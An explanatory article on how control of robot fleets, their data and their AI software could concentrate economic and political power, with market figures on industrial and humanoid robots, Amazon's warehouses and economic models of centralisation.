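# Concentration of economic and political power through control of automated production and logistics

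## What does it mean to control automated production and logistics?

In automated production and logistics, software directs the machines that make, store and move goods. Factories have used robots for decades, mostly single arms that repeat one movement. In newer systems, one program directs hundreds of machines together, and whoever can change the program can change how all of them behave at once. A "fleet" is any set of robots or driverless vehicles that one operator's software directs together.

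Fleets of automated machines do work that people used to do for wages. This renews an old question about whether the people who control machines could gain lasting power over everyone else, and whether those people would run firms or governments. The question concerns power among humans, so it assumes that the machines follow their controllers' instructions and leaves aside the separate worry that AI systems might pursue aims of their own.

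"Control" can mean several things, though, and following one parcel is a good way to pull them apart.

### The machines, the data and the intelligence layer

Suppose someone orders a kettle from Amazon. The kettle sits in a movable shelf unit called a pod. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division, describes how a central coordinator sends a robot to drive under the pod, lift it and carry it to a workstation, where a worker or a machine takes the kettle out. After packing, the parcel goes to a sorting floor, where another robot with a small built-in conveyor belt carries it to the chute for its destination and ejects it.

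The road leg can be driverless too. Tech Buzz China reports that one hub in Wuhan uses three driverless vans to supply five nearby stations, handling 5,000 to 6,000 orders a day. A subscription to one of these vans costs about 3,766 yuan a month, compared with about 9,600 for a small electric van and its driver. At 30,000 parcels a month, using the driverless van reduces the cost per parcel from 0.32 yuan to about 0.13.

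Someone can own three separate things in automated production and logistics: the machines, including robots, vans, and the buildings they work in; the data the machines record; and the intelligence layer, meaning the AI models and planning software that direct the machines.

The data that warehouse robots generate are easy to overlook. Amazon's system continuously records where every robot is, which way it faces, where it is going and whether it is carrying anything. Amazon trained four designs of AI model on such records from a worldwide fleet of hundreds of thousands of robots. The best model learned to predict each robot's next action from about 5 million robot-hours of data. In a test on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors, it forecast a minute ahead, and its estimate of the time robots lose to getting in each other's way was off by 3.4%. Amazon presents these models as a base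 for routing robots and forecasting congestion, but the test measured how accurately the best one predicts, not yet whether it saves anything in the warehouse. A fleet of 100,000 robots can collect 5 million robot-hours of data in about two days, while a newcomer with 500 robots would need more than a year.

Robots, data and trained models also differ in how people can hold them. A robot is in one place, and a court can seize it. Data and trained models cost almost nothing to copy, so several parties can hold the same ones. A single party can also keep them secret.

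### Owner, operator and supplier

Amazon owns the robots in its warehouses, runs them, and trains their models. Economists call this vertical integration, meaning that one firm owns successive stages of production. Elsewhere, these roles are often split among an owner, an operator who runs the fleet from day to day, and a supplier who makes the robots or their software.

In Texas and New Mexico, for example, Atlas Energy Solutions owns and operates driverless trucks that deliver sand to oil and gas wells, while Kodiak supplies the driving system for a fee per mile or per vehicle (Kodiak, 2025). The subscription covers sensors, software, monitoring and updates (EVMagz). According to FleetOwner's *40,000 driverless hours and counting*, the fleet has 35 trucks, with 100 planned by mid-2027. The same form of contract could be used for other freight, such as parcels.

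The Chinese maker Zelos sells delivery vans in a similar way. Its customers used to pay 220,000 yuan for a vehicle outright. Under the terms Sun (2024) describes, they could pay 49,800 yuan for the van and then 7,000 yuan a quarter for the self-driving software. Over five years, the software would cost 140,000 yuan, nearly three times the price of the van.

Buyers of warehouse robots can be less dependent on the supplier. Symbotic's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, describes the systems the company sells to retailers such as Walmart. The hardware and the "essential software" are useful to the customer only together. Most customers get a permanent licence to run the software on their own premises and buy updates and support under contracts that mostly last 15 years. The roles can also vary between the same two companies, as Symbotic itself operates several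 small automated systems that prepare online orders for Walmart.

A supplier keeps some control after the sale, and how much depends on the arrangement. Kodiak's fee covers the driverless operation itself, so a truck whose licence lapses presumably needs a human driver. A retailer with a permanent licence is safer, since its robots should keep working if it falls out with the supplier, but it still relies on that supplier to fix faults and adapt the software to new needs. A supplier can also depend heavily on one customer, which leaves it little power to dictate terms. Symbotic had about $22.5 billion of orders outstanding in June 2026, the vast majority of them from Walmart and from Symbotic's own joint venture, and it lists its dependency on Walmart among its risks.

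### Residual control rights

Nobody can write a contract that covers everything that will happen in 15 years. A retailer may want its robots to handle a container that didn't exist when it signed, or a supplier may want to train a new kind of model on the retailer's data. Whoever holds the residual control right over an asset decides what is done with it in every case that no contract or law has settled. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) extends the idea from property to any authority over actions that no enforceable contract governs.

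The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed the theory in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990. As *Delegation Rights* (2026) summarises the theory, the residual right affects how the parties bargain later, and the prospect of that bargain affects what they invest now.

Suppose a retailer has rebuilt its warehouse around one supplier's robots, and changing their software to handle the new container would be worth 10 million a year to it. If only the supplier may alter the software, it can ask for almost all of the 10 million, and an even split would give it 5 million. If the retailer may also alter the software and could hire a programmer to do it for 1 million, the supplier can't charge more than 1 million. A retailer that expects the supplier to have sole control of the software will be slower to rebuild its warehouse around the robots.

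Legal ownership can be worth less than it appears. *Delegation Rights* argues that a platform can determine the value of a user's right to an online account by controlling how software agents may act in it. Similarly, the supplier of a driving system can determine how much it is worth to own the driverless trucks that use it.

Data widen the gap because many of their uses emerge only later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which deals mainly with personal data, warns that if the party holding the data also has the residual right, it will exploit unforeseen uses and leave others to bear the harm. Warehouse records raise the same problem between firms, because the retailer that buys robots also helps, perhaps unknowingly, to train software that its competitors will later buy.

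Governments have legal power over all these arrangements, since a legislature can change contract law and many states can requisition property in an emergency. But a state that seizes an automated fleet without the supplier's cooperation may be unable to operate it.

### Economic power and political power

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs borrow the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Economic power is then the ability to set the terms on which other people get goods, work or income. Political power is the ability to make the rules that bind everyone, or to decide how officials enforce them.

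Economic and political power can exist without each other. A company may own every delivery robot in a city and still have to obey a council that caps its fees. A minister may be able to close a port without owning any of its cranes. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, described a less familiar case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. In her scenario, most people live comfortably on state handouts and still vote, but they have no say because a small group decides foreign policy and investment out of sight.

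It also matters whether one party's gain is another's loss. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models respond to requests for help in gaining power, distinguishes gaining power without taking it from anyone from gaining it at someone else's expense. A factory owner whose robots make more kettles has gained power in the first way. An owner who can now cut off a town's supplies has gained it at the town's expense, even if the kettles are cheap.

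### When inequality becomes concentration

Recent writers fear a concentration of power more extreme than today's great inequality. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar notes that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Hadshar calls this a problem in its own right, but points out that power is still widely spread. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, equal to about 0.6% of world GDP. Even that figure overstates Walmart's share of the economy, because revenue includes the cost of the goods it resells, while GDP excludes such costs.

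Hadshar uses "extreme concentration" to mean that a small number of people could make all the important decisions about the future. No single institution makes all those decisions today, so seizing one company or government would not be enough.

Stead and Hobbs instead set three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This definition requires less reach than Hadshar's but more permanence. A clique that ran the whole world for ten years and then lost power would meet Hadshar's definition but not theirs.

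Many worrying cases fall short of both. The broader term, power concentration, means a shift that lets a few people or institutions decide outcomes for many others who cannot refuse or remove them. A rich fleet owner with five competitors is an example of ordinary inequality, because customers can refuse the owner's terms and go elsewhere. If the owner became the only carrier serving a region, customers could no longer refuse, and whether this counted as power concentration would depend on whether a regulator, a court or the voters could still remove or overrule the owner.

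### Two ways to measure it

The labour share is the fraction of total income paid to workers, and the capital share is the fraction paid to owners of assets. If a warehouse adds 10 million of value a year, after paying its suppliers, and spends 6 million of that on wages, its labour share is 60% and its capital share is 40%. If it then installs robots, and value added rises to 12 million while the wage bill falls to 3 million, the labour share drops to 25% and the owners' income rises from 4 million to 9 million. 80,000 Hours estimates that spending on human labour worldwide is around half of GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year.

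Wages can rise while the labour share falls. If value added had doubled to 20 million and the wage bill had risen to 7 million, the labour share would have dropped to 35%, but the workers would have been better off. The capital share also doesn't show how many people own the capital.

The other measure deals with firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms in a market. If four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

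HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A market split equally among four firms scores 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise to 3,400.

How concentrated a fleet market looks depends heavily on which layer one measures. If four delivery companies of equal size all license their driving software from one supplier, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is 2,500 for delivery and 10,000 for the software. A regulator who looked only at delivery would miss the software monopoly.

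### The argument in five steps

The case that automation could concentrate power is a chain, and each link can fail separately.

1. **Machines replace workers.** Robots and software come to do most of the work in production and logistics that people now do for pay. If people remain necessary for some hard-to-automate part of the job, the chain weakens here.

2. **Ownership is narrower than work.** Most adults can sell their labour, but far fewer own much of a robot company. Capital income is already less evenly spread than labour income, as the economist Richard Freeman noted in IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world*. Control may be narrower still, since thousands of shareholders can own a firm that a handful of people run.

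3. **Owners gain leverage.** Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, expect owners of AI-driven robots to earn growing returns, employers to rely less on workers, and consumers to depend on the owners for goods and services. Workers meanwhile lose a bargaining chip. Labour, Hadshar argues, is a valuable thing that nobody can confiscate, and large projects have always needed a lot of it: the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Competition is the main reason to doubt this step. Owners who must undercut one another pass much of the gain to their customers and can't dictate terms to anybody.

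4. **Leverage becomes political power.** Owners can spend their wealth on influence. Hadshar adds a subtler mechanism: governments now have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and content, because such citizens work better and pay more tax, and that reason fades if a few companies supply most of the revenue. Elections and courts might hold anyway.

5. **The result is hard to undo.** A strike has no force when the strikers' work is unnecessary, and a society that depends on a fleet cannot simply switch it off. This is a claim about the future of institutions, and a strong one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone predicting it needs to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

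The chain best describes a private owner's route to power. A government can join it partway through, because officials who can give orders to the robots' operators do not need to own the robots. Spreading ownership at step 2 would therefore do little to restrain these officials.

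## Who controls the machines, the data and the software today?

Most new factory robots go to China, but they have many owners there. Two Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoid robots, though the market is still tiny. Amazon has the largest fleet of warehouse robots, and it makes the robots, writes their software and keeps their data. It is harder to say who controls the AI models for general-purpose robots, because some developers give theirs away.

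### Factory robots

*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* summarises the 2026 edition of *World Robotics*, a yearly count by the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. It reports that 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots in 2025. China installed 354,000 of these, or 59%, about nine times as many as the United States, which came second with almost 38,500.

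Chinese companies made 195,000 of the 354,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2025, or 55%. Even without exports, that is nearly a third of all the industrial robots installed worldwide that year. Their share of the home market fell from 57% in 2024 because foreign suppliers' installations in China rose 27%, while domestic suppliers' rose 15%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

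Within China, the robots are fairly dispersed. Electronics firms installed 96,400 in 2025, car makers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. No industry has a majority, let alone a single company. A car maker with a thousand robot arms has power over its own workers and suppliers, but not over how an electronics firm uses its machines. Only the Chinese state has authority over all these firms, and its national robotics strategy has encouraged the spread of robots.

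### Humanoid robots

A humanoid robot has two arms and a roughly human shape, and moves on legs or sometimes on wheels. One such machine could in principle do many of the jobs people do, in buildings designed for people. If a few firms sold most humanoids, those firms could end up supplying much of the labour in an automated economy.

Three market research firms counted the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, and their counts differ. Counterpoint Research published its count in *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Koetsier (2026) reports IDC's count in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, and TechRepublic reports Smart Analytics Global's count in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*.

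| First half of 2026 | Counterpoint | IDC | Smart Analytics Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped worldwide | over 22,000 | nearly 25,000 | about 19,100 |
| AgiBot (Shanghai) | 9,700 (43%) | 8,600 (35%) | 8,400 (44%) |
| Unitree (Hangzhou) | 7,000 (31%) | 5,000 (20%) | 5,900 (31%) |
| All other makers | about 5,800 | about 11,400 | about 4,800 |
| HHI points from the top two | 2,819 | 1,625 | 2,897 |

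Counterpoint gives enough detail to work out the Herfindahl-Hirschman index almost exactly. AgiBot's share was 43.1%, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The next four makers were Unitree with 31%, Galbot with about 5%, UBTECH with 4.4% and Leju with 2.9%:

43.1² + 31² + 5² + 4.4² + 2.9² ≈ 1,858 + 961 + 25 + 19 + 8 = 2,871

The remaining makers share about 13.6% of the market. None of them can have a larger share than Leju, which ranks fifth, so together they add at most 38 points to the index. The index is therefore between about 2,870 and 2,910, and AgiBot contributes nearly two thirds of it.

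IDC's count gives a much lower figure. AgiBot and Unitree contribute 1,625 points, and if no other maker had more than 5% of the market, the rest would add at most 225, for a total of at most 1,850. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. The humanoid market is far above that threshold on Counterpoint's numbers and close to it on IDC's.

Most of the gap comes from small makers. IDC counted about twice as many robots from them as either of the other two firms did. China has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers, according to Global Times, and many must be hard to track. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid robot shipments surge in China* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry alliance puts shipments by Chinese makers alone at over 30,000, more than any of the three worldwide totals.

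The definition of a humanoid probably matters as well. AgiBot sells full-size, half-size and wheeled models, according to the Shanghai government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). CGTN (2026) reports that only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 humanoids IDC credited to AgiBot in 2025 were full-size. Counting only full-size models would therefore have removed about three quarters of the market leader's sales. The firms may also count at different moments, since a robot can leave the factory weeks before a customer installs it.

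All three counts rank AgiBot first and Unitree second. IDC attributes 95% of shipments to Chinese makers, and Smart Analytics Global attributes over 97%. American companies shipped far fewer humanoids. Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia's figures in Fortune (2026).

The market also seems to be getting more concentrated. Counterpoint put AgiBot's market share at 31% and Unitree's at 27% in 2025 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). The top two firms therefore contributed 1,690 points to the HHI, compared with 2,819 six months later. However, six months is a short period, and one large order can move a firm's share by several percentage points.

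Shipments of humanoid robots have kept growing since. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the year's total above 38,000 (Eastmoney, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026; Vedomosti, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026; both reported on 4 December). Most of the increase came from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places.

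Few humanoid robots make or move goods yet. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, according to Counterpoint Research. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Factories install roughly 300,000 conventional robots every six months. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts the share for "industrial and commercial" uses at over 70%, but that category presumably includes robots that companies rent out to perform at events.

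The humanoid industry's revenue is also small. Smart Analytics Global expects it to total about $1.6 billion in 2026, while Symbotic's order book for warehouse systems is about 14 times as large. AgiBot's lead would give it real economic power only if humanoids replaced other machines and workers on a large scale and AgiBot were still ahead when they did.

### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon deployed its millionth robot in 2025 and calls itself the world's largest manufacturer and operator of mobile robots, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, puts the fleet at well over a million and perhaps 1.5 million by November 2026. Amazon also has more than 1.5 million full-time and part-time workers (Wilkins, 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*).

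Nearly all these robots carry things. Amazon's robotics head, Scott Dresser, said in October 2026 that the company had only several thousand arms that can pick up goods or parcels, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Amazon expected to more than double that number during 2026. For now, the robots bring shelves to people, who do most of the picking. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a site in Kent, Washington, that can handle over a million items a day with this mix of staff and machines.

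Picking items is hard because Amazon packs different products tightly into fabric bins, behind elastic bands that stop them from falling out. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes a robot that Amazon built for the job. Software first examines photographs of each bin and sends the difficult items to human pickers. For the other items, a mobile robot brings the pod that holds the bin to the Vulcan station. One arm holds the bands open while a second, with a camera and a suction tool, pulls out the item and drops it onto a conveyor. Over six months in a working warehouse, the system handled more than 12,000 customer orders with a success rate above 90%.

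That rate covers only the picks the robot attempted. According to the paper's counts, as reported by Huxiu, the station received 6,561 requests from January to March 2025. A person took over about 19% of them because the robot couldn't manage the bands or find a safe way to grasp the item. The robot made 5,157 attempts and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9% of attempts but 71.5% of requests. Amazon had also screened the requests beforehand. The system is designed to handle up to 80% of all customer requests, so at the trial's rate of 71.5% it would complete at most about 57% of all requests.

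When the robot fails, another robot has to carry the whole pod to a human station, which takes up a person's time and adds traffic to the warehouse floor. The companion robot that puts items into pods has similar trouble with clutter. It does well when it places an item into free space and less well when it must sweep other items aside, according to *Stow* (2025).

These results are from early 2025, and the robots have probably improved since. Amazon plans to use Vulcan more widely in 2027, but its record with new machines is uneven. In October 2025 it presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms that could handle about 75% of the types of items it stores. According to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), Amazon was no longer using Blue Jay by February 2026 but was keeping the underlying technology.

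The number of workers Amazon expects to do without is disputed. *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) repeats the best-known figure, which comes from a New York Times report on internal documents. Much of that figure represents people Amazon would avoid hiring as it grew, rather than people it would dismiss. GeekWire's *Amazon meets the media* reports that Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, has called predictions a decade ahead speculation and says the company's robots have so far come with hundreds of thousands of new jobs.

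Both could be right, since a company can add jobs for ten years and then stop. The Vulcan trial suggests that Amazon could not have replaced most of its pickers in 2025. But the company can already use robots to control how pickers work. Brad Greenwood, a business professor whom Wilkins quotes, points out that robots working beside people can set the pace of the work.

### Robotaxis and ports

A few firms also run most driverless taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 2,500 robotaxis in late 2025, and its main Chinese competitors were Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide. Those fleets have probably grown a good deal since. Waymo develops its own driving software and keeps the driving data, much as Amazon does in its warehouses, but it buys its cars from carmakers.

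In ports, crane manufacturing is the most concentrated layer. US congressional investigators found in 2024 that ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned company, had built nearly 80% of the ship-to-shore cranes at American ports. People still operate many of these cranes, and the ports or terminal companies own them. ZPMC is therefore a supplier, and any control it has over the cranes comes through spare parts, maintenance and software.

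### Robot software and training data

Amazon has "literally billions of hours" of navigation records from its robots, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*. That is hundreds of times what it used to train its best DeepFleet model.

Such records can improve a robot's work, at least modestly. Amazon's Robin arms lift parcels off a conveyor with suction cups. In a test that Huxiu describes, Amazon compared its best hand-written rule for choosing which parcel to lift with a model trained on past picks, over roughly 1.16 million picks each. The rule succeeded 92.28% of the time and the model 93.73%. Robin had handled over 2 billion parcels by 2023, and on that many, a gain of 1.45 percentage points would prevent about 29 million failed picks. A later method, which also adjusts the position of the suction cups, cut failures by 20% in a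 test of over 2 million picks, according to *Learning to optimize package picking for large scale real world robot induction* (2025).

Developers train robot foundation models to teach humanoids tasks such as folding a shirt, which they can't learn from warehouse navigation records. These models turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Figure AI and the start-up Physical Intelligence make them, as do the leading Chinese robot makers. Counterpoint Research reports that AgiBot planned to launch its GO-3 model in autumn 2026 and that Galbot has its own models for industrial work.

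Some of the AI models that control robots are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Physical Intelligence released the weights of its π0 model in February 2025, and Nvidia released those of GR00T N1 a month later. Google DeepMind and Figure AI kept theirs closed. Market share is a poor measure of who controls this software, because a factory that runs a free model on its own computers doesn't appear in sales figures. The developer also has little power over such a factory, because it can stop publishing new versions but can't withdraw the one the factory already has.

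Training data for robots are scarcer than models. Chatbot developers could start from the text of the internet, but nobody had a comparable store of robot movements. Companies therefore have to produce the data, often by having people steer robots through a task thousands of times. This is why so many humanoids produce data rather than do ordinary work. Leju's robots are used in several centres built for this purpose, and AgiBot's Maniformer platform collects and prepares such data.

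The makers with the most robots in use are well placed to gather the most data, and those makers are currently Chinese. Governments also hold some of the data, as IDC lists government data centres among the main destinations for humanoids. Some of the data is public, including a set of over a million recorded robot movements that AgiBot published in late 2024.

### Parts with few suppliers

Robot makers themselves depend on suppliers. Most robot joints contain an electric motor with strong permanent magnets, usually made from the rare-earth metal neodymium, and China produces roughly 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 the Chinese government began to require export licences for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them. An American robot maker that owns its factory, software and data may therefore still need the Chinese government's approval to get its motors.

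Joints also need precision gears, which turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong and exact movement. Two Japanese companies, Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems, have long led this market, though Chinese competitors such as Leaderdrive have been gaining on them. Gear suppliers are easier to replace than magnet suppliers in one respect, because a new one needs skill and machine tools but not a mine or a refinery.

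## Does AI make it worthwhile to run many sites from one centre?

A company with a hundred warehouses can direct all of them from one office or let each local manager decide. Most companies do some of both, because people on site know things that headquarters doesn't. If AI can collect and use that knowledge, one centre could run many more sites. The theory is fairly clear, but it deals more with control inside a firm than with how many firms there will be, and most of the evidence predates modern AI.

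### Hayek's knowledge problem

In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state couldn't plan an economy sensibly, because without private owners, machines and factories would have no real market prices. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) summarises Lange's scheme, in which the board would revise a price by trial and error whenever a shortage or surplus appeared.

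Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central board could have all the facts it needed. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or who has spare stock. A shipper can make a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Such facts change daily, and a report to a central office has to lump together items whose differences in location or quality may matter. Hayek concluded that decisions must rest with the "man on the spot".

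That person still needs to know something about everyone else's situation, and prices provide it. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users save tin without knowing why.

Hayek granted that a body of experts might well have the best scientific knowledge. His argument against central planning therefore depends on which kind of knowledge matters most and how easily it can be passed to a central office, and technology can change both. For example, a firm whose trucks all report their position and load can now spot half-empty journeys from one office.

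### Ownership and effort

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) turns Hayek's argument into a model and examines how AI affects it, building on Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory of residual control rights.

Suppose a delivery company has a headquarters and two depots, each with its own manager. The managers and headquarters first agree who owns the depots. Each then decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning the local streets or improving the routing software. Finally, they run the business and bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns a depot could run it alone if the bargaining failed, so ownership gives the manager a larger share and a reason to put in more effort beforehand.

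Which arrangement works better depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which directing the depots jointly multiplies the return to effort. If λ is 1.5, the same effort yields 50% more. Local autonomy, α, is the share (from 0 to 1) of that return, before any coordination gain, that a manager could still get without headquarters.

The model divides the proceeds using a standard rule, the Shapley value. The three parties are assumed to join the business one at a time, and each receives what their arrival adds, averaged over the six possible orders. A given manager arrives before headquarters in three of these orders and must then work alone, because the two managers can't team up in the model. The manager arrives after headquarters but before the other manager in one order, and last in the remaining two.

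Suppose an hour of a manager's effort produces 30 when headquarters and one depot work together, and α is 0.2, so the same hour produces 6 without headquarters. The manager's reward for that hour is then:

- if the managers own their depots: 6 × 1/2 + 30 × 1/6 = 8
- if headquarters owns both depots: 0 × 1/2 + 30λ × 1/6 = 5λ

The orders in which the manager arrives last add the same amount to both lines, so they don't affect the comparison. Managers try harder under central ownership when 5λ is more than 8, which means when λ is above 1.6. In general, the condition is:

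λ > 1 + 3α

Each party bears the full cost of its effort but gets only part of the return, so all of them tend to do too little. Headquarters always does more when it owns the depots. If the gain from coordination is large enough, everyone else does more too, and central ownership produces a larger surplus. When a depot is useless on its own (α = 0), any gain is enough. When a manager could get the full return alone (α = 1), coordination would have to multiply that return more than fourfold.

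The condition is sufficient for central ownership to be better, but not necessary. If most of the value comes from software that headquarters writes, central ownership can still be better even with a λ of 1.1, because the extra effort at headquarters outweighs the work that managers no longer do.

### When local knowledge can't move

The second result is Hayek's. Suppose that a depot is worthless without what its manager knows, and that nobody else can own that knowledge. When headquarters bargains with one manager, owning the other depot doesn't help it, because it can't use that depot without the other manager. The coordination gain therefore doesn't affect the comparison. In the example, the manager's hour earns 5 under central ownership and 8 under local ownership, while headquarters tries equally hard either way. Local ownership is therefore better, however large λ would otherwise have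 been.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI removes this obstacle by letting headquarters copy local knowledge. Software can read old paper records, learn know-how from recordings of people and vehicles at work, and find patterns that nobody had noticed. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, describe the result as a hybrid, which a computer can store and apply although no person could write it down as rules. Once the routing software has learned the streets as well as the manager has, headquarters can own both the depot and the knowledge, and the test of 1 + 3α applies again.

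Robot fleets probably weaken the case for local ownership more than AI does in the model. Amazon's robots record their positions as they work, so much of the information about a warehouse floor is in the company's system from the start. A largely automated site also has fewer people whose effort depends on what they own. A robot performs the same whoever owns it, so automation weakens the case for local ownership even where headquarters gains no new information.

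### How many sites can one centre handle?

Hayek had a further worry, which the economist Herbert Simon later made more precise: even with all the facts, a single mind could not work through them. The third result therefore limits headquarters to K sites out of N. Only those K sites benefit from the coordination gain. If all the sites are alike, central ownership wins when:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

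For a company with 100 depots and an α of 0.2, the bracket comes to 1 + 0.2 × 101/99, or about 1.204.

| Depots headquarters can handle (K) | N/K | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.2 |

If headquarters can handle only ten of the 100 depots, central control is worthwhile only if coordination makes effort twelve times as productive, which seems out of reach for almost any business. If it can handle all 100, a gain of just over 20% is enough. If coordination doubles productivity (λ = 2), central control isn't worthwhile when headquarters can handle 50 depots, but it is at 61. Such a company might therefore keep its local managers for years while its software improves, then dispense with them quite suddenly.

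Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K because models can take in hundreds of pages or more at once, answer faster than before and search very large databases, but they don't estimate λ, α or K for any real business. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership might have been the better choice even when K was 10. The falling threshold makes central ownership easier to justify, but it doesn't show whether or when a given company will switch.

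### Cookies, Walmart and the growth of chains

The chapter gives the example of Mrs. Fields Cookies, a chain of cookie shops. In the 1980s, its headquarters used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

At that stage headquarters also owned the shops, as the model would predict. All 350 were company-owned in 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe*. In February 1993 the company agreed to give its lenders nearly 80% of its shares in exchange for $46 million of debt relief, the Los Angeles Times' *Creditors Put Bite on Mrs. Fields Cookies* (1993) reported. Heavy debt and a recession explain much of this handover, so it is weak evidence against the software.

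The ownership of the shops also changed. By March 1993, independent franchisees ran 380 of the 780 shops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Forever Chipper*. The business magazine Success argued that franchising produces the best managers, because they own the business and are motivated to make it work. Mrs. Fields kept much of the control by using its software to manage quality in shops it no longer owned, while the franchisees supplied the effort. The model doesn't cover this arrangement, because in it whoever owns a shop also controls it. The supplier of a driverless truck's software can similarly keep much of the control over a truck that somebody else owns.

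Walmart centralised on a far larger scale. From 1987 a private satellite network gave its headquarters live sales figures for every product in every store. By 1991 a system called Retail Link was generating restocking orders for each store and sharing the data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters, rather than in the stores, chose what each store would stock and how much.

Over the same decades, American retailing became much more concentrated. The four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. The share of retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. *The Evolution of US Retail Concentration* (Smith and Ocampo, 2025) traces most of the national increase to chains that entered new local markets, as one would expect if headquarters had become able to run more sites.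 Concentration also rose within local markets, and a ProMarket summary of the research attributes up to a third of the increase in retail markups between 1992 and 2012 to weaker local competition.

Hardly any of this evidence concerns AI in the current sense. Mrs. Fields used an expert system, a program that follows rules written by people. Walmart used databases and satellites. Smith and Ocampo's data end in 2012. Information technology may not have been the main cause, because large chains can also buy more cheaply and build bigger stores. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies in which heavy spending on software predicts later gains in market share. Those studies are some evidence that software helps firms grow, but firms that expect to grow may also spend more on software.

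The only modern AI among the chapter's retail examples is Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic had a language model run a small shop in 2025. The shop made no profit, though newer models would probably do better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave to future research the question of whether firms that adopt AI then move decisions to headquarters. It is reasonable to expect AI to continue the centralisation that databases began, but no studies have yet tested this.

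### What could keep decisions local

One obstacle is that AI learns from records, so it does worst in situations that rarely occur. In Amazon's Vulcan trial, for instance, people had to take over some of the robot's picks.

However, someone off site can often handle a rare case. In Ide and Talamàs's model, workers pass the problems they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". The same reasoning applies to driverless vans. If a van completes 90% of its trips without help, and helping with one of the others takes a tenth as long as a trip, then one person in a control room can support 1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 100 vans. If the vans complete 99% of trips alone, one person can support 1,000. Rare cases keep people employed locally only where the problem has to be fixed by hand, such as when a parcel has jammed a door.

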